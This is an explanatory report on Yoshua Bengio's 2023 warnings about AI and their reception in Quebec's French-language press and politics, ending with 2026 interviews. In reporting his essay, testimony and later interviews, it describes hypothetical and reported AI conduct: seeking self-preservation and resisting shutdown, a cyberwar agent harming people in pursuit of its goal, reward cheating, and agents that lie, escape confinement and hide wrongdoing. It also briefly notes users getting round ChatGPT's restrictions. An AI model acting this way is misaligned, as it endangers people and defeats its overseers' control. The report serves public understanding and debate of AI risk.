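# Quebec's French-language press and Yoshua Bengio's warnings about AI, March to July 2023

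## What did Bengio sign, write and say between March and July 2023?

Yoshua Bengio is a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks that underlies systems such as ChatGPT. He has taught in Montreal since 1993 and founded Mila, the Quebec AI institute, where he was scientific director in 2023. Mila is one of Canada's three federally funded centres of AI research, according to the biography attached to his *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023). Quebec's media already knew him when he began warning the public in spring 2023 about the technology he had helped create. Radio-Canada, the French-language public broadcaster, had named him its Scientist of the Year in 2017.

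Bengio had spoken before about harms from AI, including discrimination, autonomous weapons and the concentration of power in a few companies. His 2023 warnings went further and combined two dangers: misuse, in which people cause harm with an AI system through malice or carelessness, and loss of control, in which a system pursues goals nobody intended and people can no longer stop it. In April he wrote mostly about misuse. By July he was telling American senators that loss of control might be only a few years away, though he still worried about misuse.

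### The pause letter

The first document is an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. The institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then the newest language model behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. The signatories wanted a public, verifiable pause that included every major developer, and a government moratorium if the labs would not act. During the pause, developers and outside experts were to write shared safety rules that independent auditors could check. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) excluded other AI research and products already on the market from the pause.

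Bengio's name is first in the institute's list of prominent signatories. Valérie Pisano, Mila's president and chief executive, also signed. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, and the institute had 27,565 by 5 May.

Bengio gave his own reasons for signing on 5 April in a post on his website, *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*. The Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, asks whether a person in a text conversation can tell a machine from a human. Bengio thought that current systems could pass it. "I probably would not have signed such a letter a year ago," he wrote, but AI had since advanced faster than he expected. He also thought that competition since ChatGPT had given the less careful firms an advantage, and he feared that the others would give up the transparency and open science they had developed over a decade. He suspected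 that many people inside those firms would welcome regulation that bound everyone equally.

Bengio mainly feared what people would do with the new systems. He wrote that the letter contains no claim that GPT-4 will become autonomous and threaten humanity, a claim he called technically wrong. The danger he considered both serious and likely came from people who had bad intentions or did not understand the consequences of their actions. His examples were political: disinformation, manipulation of opinion, and the concentration of power among a few people, companies or countries.

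This is a fair reading of the letter's position on GPT-4, but it leaves out other parts of the letter. Its signatories also asked, "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?", and raised a question about nonhuman minds that might one day replace us. Bengio did write that nobody could guarantee against someone building dangerous autonomous systems in the foreseeable future, and that short-term and long-term risks both deserved study. But he distanced himself somewhat from "long-termism", the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. He argued that risks are more uncertain the further off they are, and that harm to people alive today is much more tangible. In discussing whether such fears were science fiction, he pointed to harms that researchers had already documented, such as discrimination, and to drones that can kill.

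He saw only a slim chance that the technology giants would slow down, and at a press conference after the letter's release he conceded that a six-month pause would not be enough, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. He compared the effort to climate policy, where partial action still reduces later damage, and to the control of nuclear weapons, which he took as proof that states can agree to control a dangerous technology. He also asked for public funding for AI in health and climate research, which he thought far less open to abuse than general-purpose systems like GPT-4.

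### "How Rogue AIs May Arise"

Less than two months later, Bengio returned to the subject he had treated briefly in his April post. *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, an essay dated 22 May 2023, sets out definitions, hypotheses and claims in the manner of a proof. It defines a "potentially rogue AI" as an autonomous system whose behaviour could be "catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans" and might endanger societies, the human species or the biosphere. Bengio stated that no such system existed.

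Bengio's argument starts from two hypotheses. The first is that human-level intelligence is possible in a machine, because brains are biological machines. Rejecting this, he wrote, would require either a supernatural ingredient in human thought or a reason to think that intelligence depends on the material it runs on. The second is that a computer able to learn as well as a human would generally surpass humans, because it could copy itself onto many machines, pool what the copies learn, and read the whole internet, which no person can.

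From these he drew three claims:

1. Someone could build a superintelligent system (one smarter than humans across the board) that sets and pursues goals of its own.
2. Such a system would be potentially rogue unless its goals strictly included the well-being of humanity and the biosphere.
3. Someone could therefore build a potentially rogue AI as soon as the principles of superintelligence became known.

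The second claim is weaker than it seems, because Bengio himself called it basically a consequence of his definitions. If a system is much more capable than people and nobody can guarantee that it is safe, then by definition it *could* do catastrophic harm. He granted that possible harm might never happen, but replied that researchers did not yet know how to align AI systems sufficiently, meaning to make them act as people intend, and that a large gap in power between machine and human could magnify a slight error. His argument supports caution about possible harm, but it does not show how likely that harm is, and he gave no estimate.

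He then described several ways a rogue AI might arise. The fastest is for one or a few people bent on mass killing to create one, once the method is public and the hardware is cheap. He pointed to how easily users had found prompts that got around ChatGPT's restrictions within months. A rogue AI could also arise without malicious intent. A system might learn to obtain its reward by cheating, which researchers call wireheading, and then put protecting that reward above everything its makers wanted. Or competition among companies and armies might work like natural selection, with the more powerful and more autonomous systems copied at each round until one had survival as its dominant goal.

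One route he illustrated with an army. Suppose that a military organisation wants an AI agent for a cyberwar.

- Its engineers find that the agent performs better when they give it more autonomy, and since rivals are doing the same, they do.
- Commanders set a limited goal: destroy the enemy's computer infrastructure. Nobody asks for mass death.
- The agent has to work out how to reach the goal, so it forms subgoals. Gathering more data and experience is useful for almost any task, and becomes one of them.
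- The enemy population now stands in the way of the original goal, as the agent interprets it.
- The agent acts against those people. It is pursuing the goal as given, but it understood the instruction differently from the humans who wrote it.

Each step is ordinary on its own. The argument depends mostly on the last two, which require a system clever enough to outwit an army to misread or disregard what its commanders meant. Bengio compared this to how corporations behave. Society wants useful goods and services from companies but gives them a measurable substitute, profit within the law. Some of them find loopholes, by polluting and paying the fine or by lobbying to change the rule. A company can do this even when it understands what the public wanted.

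Bengio's definition of a rogue AI in this essay covers both misuse and loss of control, because it doesn't refer to anyone's intentions. The killer who builds a rogue AI on purpose is a case of misuse, and the army's agent is a case of lost control. As a start, he proposed using national law and an international treaty to ban AI systems that exceed GPT-4's abilities and have autonomy and agency. The safest AI he could imagine had no agency, only a scientific understanding of the world. He also argued for less inequality and for mental health care worldwide, reasoning that fewer desperate and hateful people would mean fewer who might want to build a rogue AI. He rejected the idea of a world government that watches every citizen, because he expected it to put its own power first.

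### The extinction statement and the Munk Debate

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) named Hinton and Bengio first, together with the heads of three leading labs: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. No leader of Meta, where LeCun was chief AI scientist, had signed. BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio warn "risk of extinction from AI" in public letter* reported that other researchers from Mila had signed.

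The sentence makes no demand and does not say how AI might cause extinction. Someone who fears an engineered virus and someone who fears a machine that resists shutdown could both sign it. That breadth was deliberate. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that it is brief in order to open discussion and show how many experts take the most severe risks seriously. Bengio's signature shows that he now considered the risk of extinction a global priority. His essay of the week before describes how he thought it might happen.

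Three weeks later, at the Munk Debate in Toronto on 22 June, he and the physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, defended the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* lists LeCun and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute as their opponents. According to a Canadian Press report reposted by the privacy association FIPA, Bengio emphasized the "dire consequences" that people with malicious intentions could bring about. LeCun answered that the many good people would have more powerful AI than the bad ones. Mitchell thought it a fallacy to imagine a machine that was smarter than humans in every respect but still lacked common sense about them.

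At the end of the evening, Bengio said, "I think I am going to reorient my research". He would work either on safe applications, such as health care and the environment, or on safety itself. The plan was tentative, but it concerned his own laboratory, whereas his earlier appeals had concerned other people's.

Before the debate, Bengio's opponent LeCun told Rudyard Griffiths, who interviewed the debaters for the Canadian outlet The Hub, that Bengio worried more about immediate threats than about an intelligent system taking over the world. That description fits Bengio's April post well but his May essay badly. Two days after the debate, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Bengio went through the arguments on both sides, partly, he wrote, because "I would really like to be convinced that we need not worry." In August, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting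 AI Catastrophic Risks*, he denied ever having said that he felt "lost" over his life's work, as a BBC headline had claimed. But in a passage quoted in a forum post about the essay, he wrote that he had paid too little attention to the possibility of losing control.

### The Senate testimony

On 25 July Bengio testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee, alongside Amodei and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. His written statement is the fullest account of his views from these months.

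Bengio had once thought that human-level AI, meaning systems at least as good as people at most cognitive tasks, was between a few decades and a century away. He now put it between a few years and a couple of decades. The short end of that range troubled him most, because he expected governments and scientists to need more than five years to prepare. He based the estimate on judgement. ChatGPT had surprised him, and although he thought that current systems still lacked parts of reasoning, his own research suggested that the missing pieces might be close. In writing, he attributed the new range to Hinton and LeCun as well, but when he spoke, according to the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he mentioned only "many top AI researchers, including myself". In answer to a question, he stressed that nobody can predict research.

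He listed three kinds of major harm. In the first, a person uses AI as a weapon, for instance to design a pathogen or a computer virus, or to run a disinformation campaign. In the second, a system used as a tool does harm that nobody intended, as when a loan algorithm treats people of colour unfairly or officers trust a subtly faulty recommendation in a nuclear crisis. The third is loss of control. If an AI cannot reach its goal once it is switched off, staying on becomes part of the goal, and anyone who tries to switch it off becomes an opponent. He argued that designers cannot count on closing such loopholes one at a time, because people tend to find a loophole only after a system has exploited it, and the first time a superhuman system does so may do too much harm.

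He wrote of the third case, "This may sound like science fiction, but it is sound and real computer science." In April he had answered the charge of science fiction by pointing to bias and drones, but in July he defended the scenario itself. Misuse still came first in his list and supplied most of the concrete examples, but he no longer discounted loss of control as a remote and uncertain risk.

Bengio based his proposals on four things that governments can influence: who has access to powerful AI, how well its goals match human intentions, how capable it is, and how much it can do in the world. He wanted licences for the companies and people who handle the most capable systems, registration of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, independent audits, and clear labels on AI-generated content. For systems with dangerous capabilities, he wanted strict rules or bans,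 backed by criminal law. He also proposed an international treaty and a United Nations agency modelled on the one that oversees nuclear energy. He cited Canada's proposed AIDA as an example of a law flexible enough to keep up, although BetaKit had reported in May that he found its progress sluggish.

His position on openness also changed. In April he regretted that companies might abandon open science. In July he described himself as a lifelong advocate of open source, but told the senators that one immediate fix was to stop releasing large trained models, because a bad actor could cheaply adapt one to a task such as trolling. Concern about misuse, rather than loss of control, led him to this stricter view.

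Bengio's most unusual request was for laboratories that would develop defences against rogue AI, because he assumed that some people will break any rule. He wanted several secure, non-profit laboratories spread across allied countries, so that if one government stopped being democratic, it would not be the only one with these defences. He told the subcommittee that good regulation might cut the probability of a rogue AI "by maybe a factor of 100". He gave no starting probability in that answer, so the figure does not show how much risk would remain, though he said it would not be zero. When Senator Josh Hawley asked each witness what Congress should do immediately, Bengio said it should spend as much on safety as on making AI more capable.

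## How did Quebec's French-language outlets report and interview him?

It is mostly unclear from the available sources how Quebec's French-language outlets covered these warnings in spring and summer 2023. Any reports or interviews that La Presse, Le Devoir, Radio-Canada and other outlets published on the pause letter, the May essay, the extinction statement or the Senate hearing were unavailable for this report, which doesn't mean there were few. The available evidence is indirect: Bengio's earlier standing in that press, material Mila gave reporters, a public conversation in Montreal, and his own account of what he had been trying to tell interviewers. Coverage from Quebec itself is available for September 2026.

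### A familiar name

Le Devoir, a Montreal daily, published six articles on AI on 22 September 2018, including one by Bengio, "Vers une plaque tournante de l'IA à Montréal" (Toward an AI hub in Montreal). The other titles, listed on Mila's website, are mostly about growth. Hélène Roulot-Ganzmann wrote about AI as an engine of economic development and about Montreal as an increasingly intelligent city. Éric Desrosiers reported that Dominique Anglade, then Quebec's economy minister, thought government would have a central role. Etienne Plamondon Emond wrote one article on AI activity outside Montreal and another on what citizens thought about the ethics of AI.

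Titles are weak evidence of what the articles contained, but only the one on ethics suggests that anything might go wrong. Bengio's own title reads like promotion of a local industry. He was also concerned with ethics at the time, and had started a discussion with colleagues in the social sciences and humanities that led to the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI in 2017 and 2018. La Presse, another Montreal daily, made him its personality of the week the following year, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio* (2019).

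By March 2023, before the pause letter came out, Bengio was already publicly warning about AI. On 20 March, Patriquin (2023), in *AI potentially 'as destructive as nuclear bombs,' Mila founder says*, reported his view that AI could endanger humankind because companies were commercialising it so fast and so few of them were developing it. The article appeared in The Logic, an English-language business news site, so it serves only as a comparison with the French-language coverage.

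### What Mila gave reporters about the pause letter

Mila (2023) sent newsrooms a notice in French through the newswire CNW at 12:01 a.m. on 29 March. It announced that several hundred figures in AI and technology, "among them Yoshua Bengio", were signing the letter that day, and it invited journalists to an online question session from 12:30 to 1:30 that afternoon. Mila offered a French version of the letter on request. The notice listed six other signatories: the historian Yuval Noah Harari, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Pinterest's co-founder Evan Sharp, and Rachel Bronson, president of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

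Quebec reporters therefore had a local name for an American story, a summary in French and an hour for questions, all on the day of the news. Mila's French notice was much less helpful on what Bengio feared. Its summary said that systems that rival human intelligence can pose serious risks to society and humanity, and that the labs should use the six months to write protocols to make these systems more accurate, transparent and trustworthy. It mentioned neither misuse nor loss of control. Mila's English news item on the signing quoted a stronger line from the letter, about labs caught in an "out-of-control race" to build ever more powerful digital minds. A journalist with only the French notice would have needed to read the letter, or ask Bengio, to learn what the danger was.

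He answered a week later in the post on his website, where he wrote mainly about misuse. Mila turned that post into a short item, *Statement from Yoshua Bengio after signing open letter on giant AI systems*, and quoted his statement that "my opinion on these topics has changed". The story of his change of mind was therefore available to any newsroom from early April, nearly two months before the British version described below.

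On 17 April, Montreal readers got a similar column in English, *A father of AI looks on from Montreal, sick with worry* (Patriquin, 2023), which described Bengio as worried "once again" about the beast he had helped spawn. Its subheading was about the forces that had pushed Google and Facebook into people's lives and already had their grip on AI. As in March, the column's stated worry was about companies, although the title focused on Bengio's distress.

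### The conversation with Harari

Bengio published his essay on rogue AI on 22 May. Two days later he spoke with Yuval Noah Harari for the first time, before a packed room at the Queen Elizabeth Hotel during C2 Montréal, an annual business conference. Harari joined by video, and the Canadian journalist Vassy Kapelos moderated. The fullest description of the event is Mila's *Yoshua Bengio and Yuval Noah Harari discuss AI, democracy and the future*, which is not independent reporting because Bengio directed the institute.

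Bengio told the audience that the pause letter had achieved its purpose. It had drawn the attention of the public and governments, and people inside the companies had been discussing it privately. He thought humans were still smarter overall than the AI tools of the day, but feared that future systems could soon get out of control. Machines as intelligent as people might be a few years or decades away, and he argued that because nobody knew which, society had to prepare for the worst.

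This argument holds even if human-level AI isn't close, as long as nobody can rule out an early date and preparation takes longer than the time that may remain. He used the same reasoning before the senators in July.

Bengio was more concrete about the short term. He said tools built on large language models could produce propaganda and disinformation, or run "personalized trolls that could convince you to vote in a certain way". He complained that most politicians wanted to talk about positive things, and argued that they had a duty to protect the public against near and distant consequences. Mila's write-up discusses existential risk before manipulation, the reverse of the emphasis in his April post.

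Harari was the more dramatic of the two. He called AI an existential risk and the first technology able to make decisions and create ideas by itself. He argued that societies had needed generations to learn to live with industry, going through Nazism and Soviet communism on the way, and that they would not survive a similar failed experiment with AI. His proposals concerned public conversation. He wanted to outlaw the counterfeiting of humans, as states outlaw the counterfeiting of money, and to make people sign up for social media in person, on paper, to get rid of bots. He also thought that only democracies have the checks needed to notice and correct their mistakes.

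Neither man would call himself an optimist. But Bengio listed goals worth the effort, including good health for everyone, education, a solution to climate change and perhaps a better-organised society. He compared the task to that of the climate movement, which has continued for decades even though its cause can look lost. "We have a moral duty to go for the optimistic solution", he told the audience of Montreal business people. Coverage that reported only the danger would have left out a good part of his message.

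### The BBC's "lost"

The extinction statement appeared on 30 May. The next day the BBC ran an interview with Bengio under the headline *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio feels 'lost' over life's work*. Bengio rejected the headline in an essay that August, calling it "a statement I never made", to the BBC or to anyone else. He wrote that he had told the interviewer the situation was emotionally challenging for people in the field, especially those who, like him, had built a career and an identity around doing something useful for society.

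The BBC also printed the first part of that remark, but followed it with a second quotation, "You could say I feel lost. But you have to keep going". Those words were in the earliest archived version of the article and were still there half an hour later, so a later editor did not add them. Without a recording, nobody can settle whose memory of the conversation is right. The two accounts are closer than the denial makes them sound, because the sentence the BBC quoted is tentative and does not mention his life's work. The headline writer connected the feeling of being lost to his life's work, and dropped the "you could say" and the resolve to keep going.

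Most of the interview was about regulation. Bengio wanted governments to register companies building powerful AI products and to audit them, which he called "just the minimum" required of makers of aeroplanes, cars or medicines. He also wanted people who work closely with the systems to be certified and to have ethical training, which he said computer scientists don't usually get. He did not think militaries should have AI powers. The BBC also reported opposing views. LeCun thought apocalyptic warnings were overblown, and Sasha Luccioni of the AI firm Hugging Face preferred to focus on "very concrete harms" such as bias, predictive policing and misinformation.

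This report has no information on how Quebec outlets handled the headline. Outside Quebec, the small French technology site PaperGeek told a similar story two days later. Laurent (2023), in *Intelligence artificielle : l'un des créateurs de l'IA exprime ses regrets*, described Bengio as expressing regrets, which is arguably closer than "lost" to what he wrote in August. In Canada's English-language press, Mannie (2023) wrote a long article for Global News on 19 June, three days before the Munk Debate. She began with the speed of events since ChatGPT's release, then turned immediately to the claim that AI could wipe out humanity, which she attributed to Bengio and Hinton among others.

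### What he was trying to explain

Bengio wrote his August essay partly to explain at length what he felt he had failed to get across in those interviews. He says he began his research career in 1986 and describes most of it as pure science. He wanted to know whether a few simple principles, like those of physics, could explain intelligence. His systems were so far from human ability that he did not consider dual use, the possibility that others might use the same results to cause harm. He now calls that "wrong and short-sighted".

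Bengio knew the argument about loss of control well before 2023. He had read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which explains how a machine's behaviour might diverge from what people intend, and he accepted the reasoning, but it changed little in practice. He thought that human-level AI was decades or centuries away, that society would benefit greatly long before then, and that laws against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons would be enough of an adjustment. He was glad that some people studied AI safety, but he carried on with his own research programme, "somehow looking the other way".

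When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, he was more impressed than reassured. The system had largely mastered language and usually at least appeared to reason. GPT-4 then showed clear progress in slow, deliberate reasoning, which he calls system 2 abilities, although its makers had probably changed little except the amount of computing power, training and data.

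That last point affected him more than it would an outsider, because he had argued in his own papers that deliberate reasoning needed missing ingredients, and he had been working for over two years on a method that might supply them. If scale alone had brought machines this far, he could not keep his old timetable. In August he gave a narrower estimate than he had given the senators, 5 to 20 years at 90 per cent confidence. He had written in his May essay that computers can pool what they learn, and he now added, for comparison, that human speech carries only about 39 bits per second.

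Bengio grew more worried about AI's consequences over the winter and spring. By his account, he first worried about misuse, because language models had absorbed a great deal of knowledge about people and society, and someone with little money, data or skill could adapt a harmless-looking one for malicious purposes. AutoGPT, a program that turned a chatbot into an agent pursuing goals on the internet, then showed him how short the step to autonomy might be. He read more widely on AI safety only after that, and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make such an agent controllable. He was recalling this afterwards, and people tidy their recollections, but the documents he signed and wrote, including the April post and the May essay, follow the same order.

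Bengio writes about his feelings more directly than the BBC's headline does, though he never uses the word "lost" about himself. He says it is painful to face the idea of having contributed to something that could be greatly destructive, and that researchers will look for comforting arguments to avoid facing it. He mentions that he often thinks of his 20-month-old grandchild, and that on some days he wishes he could dismiss the whole subject. His account suggests that he is no longer sure how to see his own work.

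Bengio admits that psychological biases probably affect his own thinking too, and certainty of doom seems to him as unscientific as dismissing the risk as science fiction. To explain how a scientist can be unsure and still sound an alarm, he borrows a story about the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard in 1939. Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10 per cent and thought the conservative course was to play it down, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. Bengio sides with Szilard on decisions, but he thinks scientists should be as cautious as Fermi about what they claim to know.

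The story partly answers a possible objection to Bengio's May essay, that he argued for drastic measures without estimating the danger, since it can be reasonable to prepare for something unlikely. But Fermi had a numerical estimate, and how much a society should give up as a precaution still depends on roughly how large the danger is.

### September 2026

Bengio raised the same themes three years later, though the evidence had changed. In an interview with AFP, the French news agency, in Montreal on 15 September 2026, he warned that humanity was "losing control" of AI and needed guardrails like those on nuclear arms. Outlets outside Quebec ran the AFP text, including RTL Today in Luxembourg, *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026), Boursorama in France, *"On perd le contrôle", met en garde le pionnier de l'IA* (2026), and Le Nouvelliste in Haiti, *IA : "on perd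 le contrôle"* (2026). They show how one agency's choice of phrase can become the headline in several countries. In the Haitian version, "met en garde" (warns) became "rencontré en garde", apparently because translation software mistook "met" for the English verb.

Noovo, a French-language television network in Quebec, also relied on someone else's reporting. Its article of 19 September, *Un des pionniers de l'IA dit qu'il est temps de «se réveiller»* (Van Dyk, 2026), is a translation from the English-language CTV News, based on an interview of Bengio by Vassy Kapelos, the moderator at C2 Montréal in 2023. The article leads with loss of control. Bengio told Kapelos that the events of that summer had shown AI systems with goals contrary to their developers' intentions and able to escape their confinement. He said the systems had been given a task and, to complete it, would sacrifice other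 aims, such as behaving well and staying confined.

That is close to the cyberwar example in his May 2023 essay, but he could now cite incidents instead of arguing from hypotheses. He told CTV that the world was waking up to something most people had taken for science fiction. He now also spoke for LawZero, his non-profit working on ways to control dangerous AI, which Van Dyk reported was due to receive 300 million dollars from the Canadian and German governments.

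On 20 September, Bengio was a guest on *Tout le monde en parle*, Radio-Canada's Sunday-evening talk show. The host opened with a former Anthropic employee's warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and asked whether this was the "IA-pocalypse", a pun on the French abbreviation for AI. Lepage-Boily (2026) reported in *Un invité de Tout le monde en parle tient un discours inquiétant*, on the entertainment site Showbizz.net, that Bengio hesitated and answered, "Peut-être" (perhaps). He added that people needed to deal with the problem and understand it better.

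Bengio described swarms of AI agents that had lied and then done wrong to avoid getting caught, and suggested that AI might design viruses and persuade humans to help spread them. In his 2023 Senate testimony, his pathogen example had involved a person misusing AI, whereas in the 2026 television interview he described AI making the plan and people helping to carry it out. Lepage-Boily found the interview chilling and thought that the actress Suzanne Clément, another guest, looked as worried as viewers at home. Online, some viewers called his appearance relevant and necessary, and others thought it lacked nuance.

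## How did Quebec commentators, scholars and politicians respond?

Politicians responded first. On 12 April 2023, two weeks after the pause letter, AI experts met members of Quebec's political parties, and people from Mila welcomed them. The same day, Frédéric Beauchemin, innovation spokesman for the Liberal Party, then the official opposition, called for a national public discussion on the future of AI. Beauchemin (2023) wrote in *Déclaration du porte-parole de l'opposition officielle en matière d'innovation* that the talks with Mila's researchers had confirmed the need for one. He asked the governing Coalition Avenir Québec to let Quebecers see, hear and understand what developing the technology involves.

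He argued on democratic rather than technical grounds that the public should hear what experts were telling its representatives. He named no particular danger, did not mention a pause, and wanted Quebec to keep its lead in the field, so a reader could have agreed with his whole argument without having heard of rogue AI.

On 27 April, the government took up Bengio's call for regulation but not his call for a pause. In *Encadrement de l'intelligence artificielle (IA)* (2023), the Cabinet du ministre de l'Économie, de l'Innovation et de l'Énergie announced that the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec, headed by the province's chief innovator, Luc Sirois, would run a consultation on how to govern AI. Pierre Fitzgibbon, the economy minister, said that AI was gradually reaching every sector and that its development and use called for guardrails. Éric Caire, the minister for cybersecurity and digital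 affairs, thought that well-governed AI could be an essential tool for modernising the state. The minister's office also noted that Quebec's innovation strategy already provided $217.2 million for AI measures.

The Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's consultation had six themes, including private investment and research, the state's use of AI, work, other effects on society, and Quebec's role in international rules. Its discussion paper, the *Cahier de réflexion* (2023), is dated 4 June, five days after the extinction statement, and opens with the remarkable growth of Quebec's AI sector. The public could respond from 8 June to 14 July, according to the Conseil's *Analyse des contributions publiques* (2023), so the questionnaire was open during the Munk Debate. The Conseil received more than 420 contributions.

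In the first paragraph of the summary of their final report, *Prêt pour l'IA*, Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy (2024) wrote that more and more experts were sounding the alarm about AI's "uncontrolled development", and gave the pause letter and Bengio's signature as their example. In context, "uncontrolled" seems to mean development without rules, rather than machines that escape their makers' control. They then said the government was concerned about governance, ethical principles, liability when something goes wrong, and the environmental impact of training models.

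Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy recommended that Quebec begin work at once on a framework law for AI. The law would cover companies and public bodies, with stricter rules for more severe risks, and an authority independent of the executive would apply it. They argued that years of laissez-faire had already led to disinformation, discrimination and surveillance, and that more powerful systems could make these worse. Their report also has a box on alignment titled "King Midas and AI", after the king whose wish was granted too literally. The box appears in the pages on research, between boxes on Quebec's leading AI researchers and worldwide research spending, which suggests that they saw alignment mainly as a problem for scientists.

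Caire first took up a recommendation to create a public register of the AI systems that the administration uses, a more modest step than a framework law. He did so on 29 February 2024, in the Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique's *Le gouvernement du Québec en action pour une administration publique accessible* (2024).

### Would anyone obey?

In an April 2023 column in The Logic, included here as an English-language comparison, Martin Patriquin believed the warning but doubted that it would have any effect. In 2021, Patriquin wrote, Google had declined to release a chatbot because it did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Then Microsoft added ChatGPT to its Bing search engine. Google lost about 100 billion dollars in market value and soon promised AI features of its own. If competition could weaken Google's caution that quickly, an appeal for voluntary restraint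 had little chance. Patriquin expected laws to fare no better, because Facebook had outgrown attempts to regulate it.

Bengio partly agreed with Patriquin, telling him that he knew of no company that had stopped training since the letter. But Facebook is a weak precedent for giving up on law, because legislators acted after it had billions of users, and Bengio was asking them to act earlier. Patriquin also described the proposed pause as a six-month halt to feeding data to AI, which is much broader than the letter's limit on systems more powerful than GPT-4.

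Bengio later conceded in University Affairs' *'We haven't yet had an AI Hiroshima'* that companies had "kept doing what they were doing". But he thought the letter had succeeded in changing the minds of the public and decision-makers and in making it easier for researchers to speak. He said many had been worried but kept quiet for fear of being judged. This is his own assessment of a campaign he helped lead, though the consultation in Quebec is consistent with it.

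### The present and the hypothetical future

Outside Quebec, Snyder (2023), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to humanity?*, reported for The Logic that many Canadian AI leaders rejected the extinction statement. Some argued that apocalyptic talk would delay the rules AI needed. Nicole Janssen of the Edmonton company AltaML had paid the statement little attention because she found it "outlandish".

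Parliament was already considering AI rules in AIDA, introduced in June 2022 as part of a larger bill on privacy and data protection. AIDA would have banned "reckless and malicious" uses of AI, according to The Canadian Press' *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio to focus on safer uses of AI* (2023). A commissioner and the industry minister would have overseen it, and offenders would have faced financial penalties. The bill set out general principles and left the details for later. Bengio supported that approach, but in CTV News' *AI guru Yoshua Bengio says regulation too slow, warns of 'existential' threats* he said the plan to bring the rules into force no sooner than 2025 was far too slow.

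So Bengio was pressing for the law that his warnings were supposed to delay. Passing it quickly meant leaving details for later, which would let the law adapt to new systems but require legislators to vote before they knew what companies would have to do. AIDA never took effect because the bill died in January 2025, when prorogation ended the parliamentary session.

Bengio heard a more careful version of the objection on 14 August 2023, at a panel in Montreal on the major risks of generative AI. He had initiated the event, which took place at Mila as part of a series that Mila organised with two research networks, Obvia and IVADO. Juliette Powell, a technology consultant and author, moderated. Bengio, Lequesne and colleagues (2024) published the participants' short written answers in *Dialogues interdisciplinaires* the following April. Two panellists, the computer scientist Golnoosh Farnadi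 and the legal scholar Claire Boine, were not available to write any.

Caroline Lequesne, a law scholar at the Université Côte d'Azur in France, called the darkest scenarios possible and perhaps even probable, but so far unproven. She wrote that governments should anticipate them without devoting all their political energy to them, because that would mean "the sacrifice of the present in the name of a hypothetical future". People were already using AI to manipulate public opinion and to make pornographic deepfakes. If governments neglected such harms, she argued, they would be telling the poorest and most vulnerable, who suffer first, that they didn't count, and telling companies and public agencies that they could carry on as before. She preferred the European Union's approach, in which obligations increase with the risk.

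Bengio replied that laws should cover both current and anticipated harms, with closer scrutiny of the graver ones. He noted that human rights violations were already documented, and he thought there could be fewer of them if the people who decide how to use AI were more representative of society.

The remaining disagreement is about how to divide attention and money. Some of Bengio's measures would also serve Lequesne's purposes, since an independent audit can look for both discrimination and dangerous capabilities. Others would compete with her priorities. The secure laboratories he wanted for defences against rogue AI would do little for the victim of a deepfake, and he asked for investment on the scale of the space programme.

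Sonja Solomun, deputy director of McGill University's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, thought preventing harm was too small an aim. She argued that even if engineers removed every known defect from an AI system, it would still embody political choices, depending on where and how people used it, so the misalignment Bengio worried about would remain. She wanted the public to ask first whether a given use should exist. She favoured a ban, for instance, where surveillance becomes a condition for getting housing or education.

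She said that when a climate model predicts a bad future from past data, people try to change what they do so that the prediction fails. She proposed treating discriminatory AI results the same way, as a diagnosis of a future to avoid.

### Can a machine without a body outthink people?

Jocelyn Maclure, a philosopher at McGill who was also president of Quebec's commission on ethics in science and technology at the time of the panel, disagreed with Bengio about the facts. He thought existing systems posed major risks and wanted binding rules urgently. But he saw nothing in recent progress to suggest that an autonomous superintelligence beyond human control was imminent, or even likely. He found no good reason to believe that inorganic things with no will of their own would try to dominate civilisation, or that they could.

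Maclure offered reasons why intelligence might depend on what it is made of, an argument that Bengio's May essay had left open to doubters. He argued that animal intelligence is the product of a long evolution that allowed living organisms to adapt and reproduce, and that some of its properties may be impossible without living cells. Human thinking also involves desires, emotions and intuitions, not only reasoning. He drew on a school of cognitive science that regards the mind as embodied, embedded and enactive, meaning that thought depends on having a body, living in a natural and cultural environment, and acting in it. Even giving an AI a robot body might not be enough. He pointed out that a thorough materialist can hold all these views.

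Bengio, answering the same question, wrote that intelligence comes in many forms, so a system can excel at some things and fail at others. He saw nothing in neuroscience or AI research to suggest that human intelligence was the highest possible. A future AI might also understand the world, and the morality of actions, very differently from people. But he found the "singularity", in which machine intelligence grows without bound, implausible because many problems are too hard for any realistic amount of computing. On the question of will, he wrote that the simplest disaster he could imagine starts with people deliberately giving a powerful AI the goal of preserving itself, which some already said they wanted to do.

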